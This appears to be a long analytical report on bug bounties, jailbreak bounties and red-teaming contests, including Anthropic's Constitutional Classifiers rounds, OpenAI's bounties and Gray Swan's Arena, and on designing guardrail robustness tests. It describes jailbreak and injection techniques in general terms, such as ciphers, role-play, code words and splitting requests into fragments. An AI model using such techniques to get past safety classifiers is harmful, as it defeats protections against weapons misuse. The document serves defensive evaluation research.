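Reviewers decide which reports enter the record, and they have become much busier. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026. A surge of low-quality submissions had reduced the share confirmed as vulnerabilities to below 5%. By April the share had recovered to about 16%. Ending payment may have discouraged careless reports, but AI models were also improving, which may explain part of the recovery.

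Several other programs have stopped paying. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, by Garland (2026), reports that Google suspended its open-source bounty, one of the two comparison programs in the 2024 study. Google said the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for open-source projects, also paused payouts, so Node.js still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. If hunters respond to payment as they did in the 2024 study, fewer will look for flaws in these projects.

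GitHub kept its bounty but restructured it. From July 27, 2026, GitHub (2026) pays much less in its public program than in a permanent program for invited hunters:

| Severity | Public program | Invited hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The invited program is open to hunters who have found one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. Hunters without a good enough record on HackerOne get up to four initial submissions to the public program. GitHub considers this enough for a newcomer with a genuine finding, and a company with a growing queue has to limit reports somehow. But these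 rules favor people who have already found the kinds of flaw that GitHub rewards, so someone with an unusual approach and no record gets fewer attempts and less money.

Reputation may also affect how reviewers judge a report. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports that had received different decisions. The hunter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs and the worse result in 25%. In the rest, the two hunters had equal reputations. This may be bias, but experienced hunters may also write clearer reports or choose products where a flaw does more harm. In one pair, the reports went to different companies, and the one that rejected its report said the flaw couldn't be used to change anything sensitive.

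Most reports that triage rejects never become public, so researchers who study disclosed reports see few of them. Companies had accepted 86% of the 9,942 disclosed reports that Zheng and colleagues collected, far above the rate at curl. Successful fixes can also be missing from public records. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, a 2026 survey, describes evidence that open-source developers fix many security flaws without announcing them.

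### How AI changes the mix of reports

AI tools also change which flaws people find. Liu and colleagues studied 101 open-source projects, which received 120,918 bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026. Most were ordinary reports, not bounty submissions. The share with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Reports of bugs that AI had found rose from 23 in all of 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

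| How the bug came to light | AI found the bug (%) | No known AI involvement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | 51.5 | 5.6 |
| Using the software | 13.9 | 65.7 |
| Automated testing with unusual inputs (fuzzing) | 4.3 | 0.7 |

As AI finds more of the bugs, the record will probably include more flaws visible in the code and a smaller share of those that appear only in use. AI may have found a larger share of the bugs than these figures suggest, because Liu and colleagues could identify AI involvement only from what people wrote in the reports and discussions.

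Maintainers had neither confirmed nor rejected 62% of AI-found bugs by the end of the study, and they did less work on these reports than on comparable ones without AI. When they rejected an AI-found bug, it was more often because the report made an incorrect claim. A flaw can therefore be reported to a project and still be missing from any count of confirmed vulnerabilities.

Companies can do some of the checking before they send a report. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. This saves maintainers a lot of work, but the record then also depends on which kinds of flaw the checking process can confirm.

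### Do bounties widen coverage?

Bounties can still reveal flaws that a company would otherwise miss. Maillart and colleagues found that programs with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many valid reports, while individual hunters tended to run out of flaws they could find. They take this as evidence that each hunter brings different skills and ways of thinking, so a large crowd finds more than a few experts could. They therefore advise companies to keep recruiting new hunters instead of concentrating on those who have already done well, which is nearly the opposite of what GitHub's new payments do.

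The correlation between the number of hunters and the number of reports doesn't prove that more hunters cause more reports, because a program with many easy flaws would also attract more hunters. The Google study provides stronger evidence. After the reward increase, newcomers contributed more vulnerabilities in every high-value category than newcomers had in the previous six months, and these came from several people rather than one exceptional hunter.

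HackerOne argues that AI-assisted research is also increasing coverage, and some of the newer reports are clearly useful. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of AI-found bugs after reproducing the bugs themselves. Maintainers accepted about 70% of the reports and had not yet decided on most of the others.

A bounty can therefore make a product safer even when its record is a poor guide to which flaws are common. Each confirmed report is good evidence that a flaw existed, whatever led the hunter to look for it. It's much harder to tell how much bounties add to a company's own security work. Wang and colleagues could not determine whether Google's engineers and automated tools would have found the same high-value flaws anyway. Answering that would require comparing the hunters' finds with Google's internal records.

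## What jailbreak bounties and contests have and have not shown

A jailbreak bounty gives participants less freedom than a software bounty. The company sets the forbidden questions, decides how detailed an answer has to be to count, and usually pays most for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has published detailed results from several rounds, all of which tested a defense called Constitutional Classifiers.

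### Guardrails trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built this defense without first collecting attacks from users. They began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One example permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category, and the team used software to translate, paraphrase and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained two guardrails on the results, one that screens the user's input and one that checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

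Written rules let a developer cover a dangerous topic before anyone has attacked a model on it. But the training still drew on reported attacks, both for the disguises and for the descriptions of known jailbreaks that a model read before writing new ones. An unreported technique could therefore be missing from the training data. The output guardrail still gives some protection in that case, because a plainly worded harmful answer looks the same however the user obtained it.

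Anthropic also generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts for an automated test. Its summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports an attack success rate of 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the guardrails. According to the paper, the guardrails blocked over 95% of a held-out set of 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training disguises, including some entirely new ones.

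This is a harder test than replaying familiar attacks. But many of the techniques came from published papers or Anthropic's own testers, and nobody revised the prompts after seeing how the guardrails responded. Sharma and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks in their dataset as possible within limits on false alarms, which may have slightly inflated the result.

### The first bounty and the public demo

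For the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated. Over two months, the participants tried to get an early version of the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. One appeared to, but only because a software bug let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the output guardrail had raised an alarm.

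In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demo to the public, and four teams got answers to every question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic called the second team's jailbreak borderline because it needed changes for some questions and included parts of the answer to the last one.

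| | First bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 3,242 to 7,417 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four types of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry after learning which answers had passed | Automated grader |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report, scaled by questions answered | $10,000 for the first to pass all eight, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
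| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The public found one universal jailbreak and the invited group found none, but this doesn't show that the public was better at finding jailbreaks. The system the invited group attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. Anthropic reworked the guardrails to refuse far less before the public demo, and presumably used the new version there. The demo also had fewer questions and faster feedback. Even without these differences, a gap of one jailbreak could easily be due to chance.

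The effect of the prizes is also unclear. Anthropic announced them on the third day, and all four teams passed on the sixth and seventh days. The money may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to keep trying, but the teams may have needed several days even without prizes.

In the first bounty, participants with the best reports mostly reworded the questions until they looked harmless, or asked for very long answers that scored points through volume. No successful report included well-known universal jailbreaks such as many-shot. In the demo, successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. These are old techniques, and Sharma and colleagues had trained the input guardrail to block attempts to set up coded communication. The demo is therefore better evidence that persistent attackers can make known techniques work than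 that unreported techniques remain.

The prompts from the first bounty make a poor static test because a model with no defenses can get a low ASR on them. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random 10% of the prompts on a model with no safety training and found an ASR of only about 16%. They think participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the guardrails, so even an unprotected model often gave nothing harmful. Ordinary safety training lowered the ASR to about 14%, and adding both guardrails lowered it to 0.5%.

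### What counts as a universal jailbreak

Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need help with many steps to make a weapon and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker may also be able to look up a missing step elsewhere or try another jailbreak on it.

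A looser criterion would have changed the first bounty's headline result. In nine of the reports, the model answered more than six of the ten questions with half the detail an unprotected model gives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, and the jailbreaks in these nine reports would probably meet that definition. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report had more than five successful answers.

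Participants' combined results were also better than any one person's. The hardest question had four successful reports and the easiest had over 30, so people who pooled their methods could have got half-detailed answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues believe the scores overstate how useful many of these answers were, since long answers could earn points without much harmful content. At full detail, the best participant answered six questions across all of their reports.

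Sharma and colleagues report these partial successes and paid for some of them, but a reader who sees only "no universal jailbreak" will miss them. Anthropic's chart for the demo shows that 339 people passed the first question, which is also the number of participants. Anthropic therefore seems to have counted as participants only those who passed at least one question. If so, every participant got the system to reveal something it was meant to withhold, and we can't calculate the success rate among everyone who tried, because the total leaves out people who failed the first question.

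### Later rounds and the newer classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in an invitation-only program. The program began with people from the earlier program but also accepted new applicants. Participants first tested updated guardrails on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved on to Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues report results for four versions of the defense. Two kinds of attack had worked against the older design, which judged inputs and outputs separately. One scattered pieces of a request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, and the other had the model answer in code words. An "exchange" classifier counters both by reading the answer together with the request. The two-stage version uses less compute because it sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. The production version's first stage is a check of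 the model's internal activations, which takes little compute.

Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions. The table counts these jailbreaks and, separately, those that got answers to all eight.

| Version | Attempts | More than five questions | All eight questions | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts |
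|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 |

The zero for the two-stage version means that no jailbreak produced answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. For the other versions, answers needed only half that detail to count.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production version as the most robust they tested. It does have the lowest rate, but the counts are too small to rank the versions with confidence. If the production version were exactly as vulnerable as the older design, and each attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of producing one or none. The chance of finding no universal jailbreak would be about 32%. Real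 attempts are less informative than this because one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

The newer design is likely to be better than the older one, because reading both sides of a conversation removes an obvious weakness. But the bounty results alone are also compatible with little or no improvement.

The rules also changed between versions. Starting with the two-stage version, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for those that answered fewer questions. It also replaced four of the eight questions and let participants practice on the old ones. Someone with a jailbreak that worked on six questions now had more reason to keep improving it, but less reason to report it if they got stuck. The lower reward for partial jailbreaks could have reduced the number of high-risk vulnerabilities reported, although the exchange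 classifier had a similar rate under the earlier rules.

Bounty participants also missed attacks that other people found. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty participants had made 569,000 attempts without finding one. This is unusually direct evidence of selection bias because the two groups attacked the same defense and got different results.

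Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a public summary of the newer work, reports one universal jailbreak from the first generation's bounty. That count matches the February demo, but the first bounty had none, and Cunningham and colleagues list four for their version of the older design. Readers of the summary alone could reasonably think universal jailbreaks were rarer than they turned out to be.

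A jailbreak can also pass the test while making the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that two of the attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Counting both as successes would hide a large difference in how much they help an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this difference suggests attackers can probably find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's abilities.

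Anthropic reuses participants' submissions. For one comparison of guardrails, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never been in the training data, so a guardrail couldn't score well by recognizing a particular person's prompts. This split doesn't hold out attack families, because people in the training and test sets may have used the same technique. The best single guardrail based on the model's activations had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on this static test.

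### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 that pays for prompt injections but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, an injection has to make a user's agent leak private data or take a harmful action at least half the time. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and the company can take specific steps to fix them.

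The 50% rule saves reviewers from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. An injection that works one time in five would not qualify, yet someone who planted it in ten emails would succeed at least once 89% of the time if the attempts were independent. A test built from paid reports would therefore include few unreliable attacks, although attackers can easily use them at scale.

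Private programs with narrower goals cover jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked vetted researchers for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions, each in a new chat. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and the first team to answer all ten with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and required that the prompt not set off moderation. It kept the $25,000 prize but no longer listed one for using several prompts, which could instead earn smaller discretionary awards. In July 2026, OpenAI made the program ongoing and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

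Under the earlier rules, only the first universal jailbreak earned the full prize. A second team that found the same jailbreak would have had little reason to report it, so OpenAI would have few of the repeat finds needed for a capture-recapture estimate.

In November 2026, OpenAI raised rewards in a different program, the one for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a core product ordinarily earns at most $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also added larger bonuses for loyal participants and separate bonus funds for newly launched features.

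For comparison, Quinn reported that the Safety Bug Bounty paid at most $7,500 when it launched. If bounty hunters respond to money as they did at Google, the November increase will bring in more reports of software flaws and may draw some people away from prompt injection. The effect could be small, because finding a flaw in server code and getting an agent to follow a hidden instruction take different skills. A rise in OpenAI's security reports after November would be weak evidence about whether its models had become easier to jailbreak.

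The three programs cover quite different attacks:

| Program | Main target | Jailbreaks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection and other misuse of agents | Excluded | Public |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Preset biology questions | Universal ones, with discretionary awards for partial success | Private |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Preset questions about weapons | Universal ones, with smaller payments for partial success | By invitation |

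Neither OpenAI program offers a fixed reward for a narrow jailbreak, one that reliably produces one dangerous answer but fails on most other questions. Anthropic's payments grew with the number of questions answered, but its later rules reduced the reward for narrow jailbreaks. These records therefore probably contain fewer narrow jailbreaks than people could find, whatever share of actual misuse such jailbreaks account for.

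### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, runs public contests on an online platform called the Arena. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a prompt injection competition that opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until November 2.

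New scenarios make it harder to win by reusing old prompts. Several sponsors can also learn from the same attackers, which may reveal techniques that one company's own program would miss. But Gray Swan chooses the scenarios and builds the simulated environments, so an attack that depends on an unusual feature of a real product may never be tried.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants in the first competition, in September 2024, found it fairly easy to jailbreak models from every company. They jailbroke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Fredrikson says models have since become much more robust. This is his recollection, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the large improvements in other tests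 of newer models.

Fredrikson also says that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. The best contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's online community, and he says the number hasn't fallen, but only because Gray Swan has worked to keep people engaged.

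A contest with fewer capable attackers would usually take longer to produce a jailbreak, even if the model were no more robust. Suppose each capable contestant working alone would need 200 hours on average to find a jailbreak, with the same chance of success every hour. The first jailbreak would take about two hours on average with 100 such contestants and about ten hours with 20, so the same model would appear five times as robust in the smaller contest. Contest organizers could avoid this mistake by reporting the total hours of skilled effort alongside the time to the first success.

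The redesigned Arena offers beginner challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing to attract a wider range of contestants. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of practice. If so, the new contestants may bring different ideas, but those who learn from the same exercises may also pick up the same habits.

### Attacks that stay secret

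OpenAI's biology bounties in July 2025 and April 2026 put every prompt, answer and finding under a nondisclosure agreement. Gray Swan also runs private contests in which vetted participants sign such agreements and sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards. The case for secrecy is strong when a working jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, especially before the developer has fixed it.

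Secrecy also makes the reporting probability depend on whose collection we mean. A jailbreak submitted to OpenAI is reported for OpenAI, which can train on it and test against it, but unreported for an academic building a public benchmark or another company training a guardrail. Public collections may therefore lack many of the attacks that took the most skill, because the best-paid programs for universal jailbreaks are private. Gray Swan's top public contestants may also move on to private work, where the public is less likely to see what they find.

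A company can publish useful information without releasing the prompts. Cunningham and colleagues give the number of attempts, successful jailbreaks and hours worked, and describe the two techniques that defeated the older design. If they also gave a count for each attack family, outsiders could check whether public tests cover the techniques that work in private ones.

Secret programs can also miss a jailbreak because its finder dislikes the terms or because it doesn't qualify for the main prize. In May 2025, Anthropic partly addressed this by accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had seen on social media and other public forums. This can bring in attacks from people who never applied to the bounty, but only if they shared them where others could see them.

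## How to design a robustness test that allows for unreported attacks

Testers can't include an attack that nobody has reported, but they can search for new attacks themselves and check how a guardrail handles techniques missing from its training.

Suppose a company builds a guardrail for a customer-service assistant. The company has 4,000 reported attacks, 1,000 from each of four families: role-play, encoding, false claims of authority and slow multi-turn attacks. It trains the guardrail on a random 90% of them, and the guardrail misses only 4% of the rest. All numbers in this example are invented.

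### Splitting by family

A random split puts every family in both the training and the test data, so the 4% mostly reflects techniques the guardrail was trained on. To remove this error, the company could train four copies, leaving a different family out of each copy's training data, and test each copy on the family left out.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, used both kinds of split to test a detector trained on synthetic prompts. Its accuracy was 100% with a random split, but fell to 75.5% when Akhi held out obfuscated attacks, attacks split into pieces and attacks in other languages. The detector still caught every attack from the families in its training data, even with new wording, but only 18% of the obfuscated ones. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar techniques.

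The result can depend heavily on how the tester groups attacks into families. Fomin compared holding out one dataset at a time with holding out a whole category. Holding out the whole category lowered accuracy on plain harmful requests from 71% to 45% but hardly changed accuracy on indirect prompt injections. On one injection dataset, accuracy rose by about ten points. The company should therefore define its families before seeing any results, then repeat the test with broader and narrower ones.

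This test requires an extra round of training for each family, which took minutes for Fomin's simple classifiers but could take a lot of compute for a large guardrail. It also tests the retrained copies, not the finished product, so it measures how well the training method works when a family is missing from the training data.

### Splitting by date

The company could also train on attacks reported before January 2026 and test on later ones. This imitates what happens after release, when attackers move to other techniques. However, the tested version can't learn from the newest attacks.

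A date split can still be too easy, because people keep reusing old jailbreaks, as they did in the ten-month study described earlier. The company should give a separate result for attack families first reported after the cutoff. Even those may not be new, since someone could have used an attack privately for a year before reporting it.

The split also fails if the company built its guardrail on a language model trained on the later attacks. Rando and colleagues point out that developers rarely publish their exact training data, and argue that a truly held-out test set hardly exists anymore. Using a base model released before the cutoff would avoid this problem.

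### Keeping a private set

The company could pay outside writers for several hundred new attacks and keep the prompts from the training team, so that the guardrail isn't trained on them. Public tests don't last long; *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites an analysis that found most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity". But outsiders can't check the prompts in a private set, or how the company labeled them, unless an independent group holds the set.

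A private set of prompts can leak without anyone publishing it. If testers send the prompts to another company's online guardrail, the other company may store and train on them. The training team can also overfit to prompts it has never seen, by trying many versions of the guardrail and keeping the one with the best score. To detect this, the company could set aside a random half of the prompts and use them only once, just before release. If the guardrail does much better on the other half, the company has probably tuned it to that half.

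Regularly replacing the prompts also helps, but keeping them secret doesn't widen the range of attacks the test covers, because writers who learned from public jailbreaks will probably write more of the same kinds.

### Matching new and old attacks

Suppose the guardrail catches 96% of the old attacks and 70% of the private ones. To check whether the private attacks are harder, the company could give both sets to another guardrail that has trained on neither. If that guardrail catches 80% of the old attacks and 65% of the private ones, difficulty might explain about 15 points of the 26-point drop, and unfamiliarity the other 11. This is a rough estimate, because an attack that is hard for one guardrail to catch can be easier for another. Matching the two sets in topic and subtlety would make the estimate more reliable.

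The set also needs harmless messages in the same form as the new attacks. Akhi added 24 obfuscated and split-up attacks to the detector's training data. This seemed to fix the problem, as accuracy on harmless prompts and the remaining attacks of those kinds, taken together, rose from 66.7% to 96.5%.

Akhi then wrote prompts with new encodings and structures, half of them harmless. With the 24 examples, the detector caught 96% of the malicious encoded prompts, up from 23%. But it allowed only 9% of the harmless encoded ones, down from 92%. It had learned to flag almost anything encoded, which a test with only ordinary harmless prompts would not have shown. Writing the harmless versions may double the work, and it helps only if they resemble messages that customers might send.

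### Adding an adaptive stage

The test so far contains only prewritten attacks, so the company should also run an adaptive test on the finished guardrail. The company should state how many queries the attackers get for each request, what they know about the guardrail and what feedback they receive. In this example, they get 50 queries and learn only whether the guardrail blocked each one.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how much computation an attack can take. For a single request, PAIR can use up to 60 responses each from the target, the attacker and the judge. GCG with its default settings runs the target model 256,000 times.

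An adaptive test can also fail because of a programming mistake. In one GCG experiment, Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling invisible spaces lowered the attack success rate by 28%. Even among reasonable setups, GCG's success rate against the same model ranged from 71% to 85%. The company should first check that its attacker can beat an undefended model. It should also include some skilled human attackers, who may find attacks that an automated attacker misses.

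### Reporting each family and the worst one

The company's final report might look like this:

| Family | Missed, random split (%) | Missed, family held out (%) | Requests broken within 50 queries (%) | Harmless look-alikes blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 2 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| Encoding | 3 | 55 | 25 | 35 |
| False authority | 2 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Multi-turn | 9 | 28 | 60 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 25 | 30 | 11 |

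The original 4% poorly predicted how the guardrail would handle an unfamiliar technique or a persistent attacker. Multi-turn attacks are the most urgent problem, because 60% of requests get through. The guardrail seems to handle encoding well after training, but it blocks a third of harmless encoded messages. The company should state that the average gives every family equal weight.

Reporting miss rates by attack family requires enough prompts in each family. If the guardrail misses none of 30 attacks, the 95% interval for its true miss rate still extends to about 12%. A family can also have the highest measured miss rate by chance. If ten families of 30 prompts each all had a true miss rate of 10%, the highest measured rate would average about 19%. The company should test the worst family again on new prompts before drawing conclusions about it.

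### Distributional attack success

Even within a family, results can depend on the attacker's settings. In May 2026, Maple and colleagues proposed that researchers report how an attack performs across all the configurations they try. They call this distributional reporting, and it uses two measures in addition to ASR. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration with the average one:

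VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of 0 means that every configuration works equally well, while a value near 1 means that the best is far above the average. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks:

UC = |⋃ *S*(*v*)| / |*P*|

Here *P* is the set of requests, *S*(*v*) is the set broken by configuration *v*, and the union covers every configuration tested.

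Maple and colleagues calculated both quantities for the PAIR and bijection-learning tests described earlier and for the same attacks on other models. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

| Attack and target | Mean ASR (%) | Best ASR (%) | VSM | UC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7 | 69 | 0.425 | 88 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6 | 75 | 0.312 | 93 |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 15.9 | 81 | 0.803 | 100 |
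| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1 | 52 | 0.864 | 85 |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | 17 | 0.842 | 43 |

The best configuration always missed at least 18 requests that others could break.

VSM depends heavily on which configurations the researchers include. The best bijection results on all three models came from settings in which the "code" left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was effectively in plain English. On Mistral-7B, counting only the six settings of this kind lowers VSM from 0.80 to 0.19, but UC only from 100% to 95%. Researchers could therefore raise an attack's VSM by adding settings that hardly ever work. Maple and colleagues ask authors to list the configurations they tested, which would at least let readers notice this.

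UC cannot fall as researchers add configurations, partly because each one is another attempt. With three rounds of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If these successes were independent, the templates together would have broken about 93% of requests, slightly more than the actual 88%. The gain may therefore come more from extra attempts than from differences between the templates. Running the best template three times would help separate these effects.

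Maple and colleagues argue that an attacker who tries several configurations can do more than the best single configuration's attack success rate (ASR) shows. They add that reporting results for the other configurations should take little extra work, because researchers often run several anyway. Published averages can't replace these results because they don't show which requests each configuration succeeded on.

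### What AI-generated attacks cover

With a language model, testers can generate thousands of attacks without waiting for reports. But they will miss any attacks the model can't generate, and rewarding it for successful attacks may narrow its range further.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured this narrowing by training an attacker and a defender against each other in three separate runs. The attacker earned a reward only when an attack worked. Tava used numerical summaries of the attacks' text to measure how much attacks on the same request differed from one another before and after training. By the final check, the attacks had lost 37% to 39% of their original diversity, while the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

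Requests presented as fiction or hypotheticals also grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% near the end, while obfuscation and claims of authority almost disappeared. A company that built a test from the later attacks would learn little about those last two families of attack.

A single diversity score can miss a shift in the attack families a generator uses. Tava's three runs lost similar amounts of diversity, but hypothetical framing made up 79% of successful attacks at the end of one run and 32% in another. A company should therefore report which families its generator used as well as how varied the text is.

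Some of the measured loss may be due to attacks getting longer, because longer texts tend to score as more similar. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the loss to between 28% and 32%. A program assigned the family labels, and no human checked them.

Success and diversity don't always conflict. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that, among trained models, the more successful attackers also tended to produce more diverse attacks. An untrained model's successful attacks were still slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers.

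A robustness test's result also depends on what researchers measure. *RedTopic* (2025) found that attack methods with higher success rates covered a narrower range of harmful topics, while variety in wording had little to do with success. One earlier method that explicitly rewarded varied wording still covered few topics.

Several groups have tried to make generators search more widely. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains several specialized attackers instead of one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes coverage of different kinds of threat in the search goal and compares methods using the same number of queries. Both approaches should reduce repetition, but researchers can only set targets for kinds of attack they already know. Good-Turing estimation could indicate how many more attack families the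 same generator would produce, but not how many it would never produce.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Changing what people report would help with attack families that the company hasn't thought of and its generators don't produce. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies' rules discouraged such reports. The companies' terms of service often prohibited jailbreaking even for safety research, and researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney.

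Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers therefore shared their findings only with close contacts or studied milder attacks. If this is common, it lowers the reporting probability most for dangerous attacks. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did this research, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who was deterred completely.

Under a proposed legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a proposed technical safe harbor, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would offer an independent way to get access or appeal a suspension. The legal promise would cover civil claims but not criminal charges, so it might not protect someone who tests whether a model produces illegal images.

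Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The safe harbor covers only systems that the customer owns or controls, and the announcement does not mention account suspensions.

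The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to track and report serious incidents, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, the final version of which keeps a requirement for independent external evaluation, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge. This should bring in more outside testers, but a jailbreak found before it does harm would probably not count as a serious incident.

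### Paying for and recording different things

A bounty could pay a bonus for a new attack family even if the finder has demonstrated it only on a mild request. The response to Google's higher rewards suggests that people would look for what the bonus covers. Deciding what counts as new would be difficult. Rando and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for a novel attack, so finders could present small variations as new techniques. The company could pay the bonus only if the attack and several rewordings of it get past a guardrail trained on every attack family the company knows.

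Contests could also record failed attempts. Suppose a company receives no reports of successful multi-turn attacks. This is reassuring if people made 3,000 serious attempts, but means almost nothing if they made ten. An online platform can log attempts automatically, although it will miss any that people make elsewhere before entering.

Developers could also share reports that list each attack's family, the models it worked on, the number of attempts and whether others had found it independently. Repeat finds would provide the overlap needed for capture-recapture. But if every developer trained its guardrails on the same reports, those guardrails might end up with the same gaps.

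### Does wider disclosure help attackers?

Published attacks can help people who couldn't have invented them. In the agent-swarm experiments, strategies from an older model helped the weaker attacker far more than the stronger one. Publication also doesn't guarantee a fix, as the Mousetrap attack showed.

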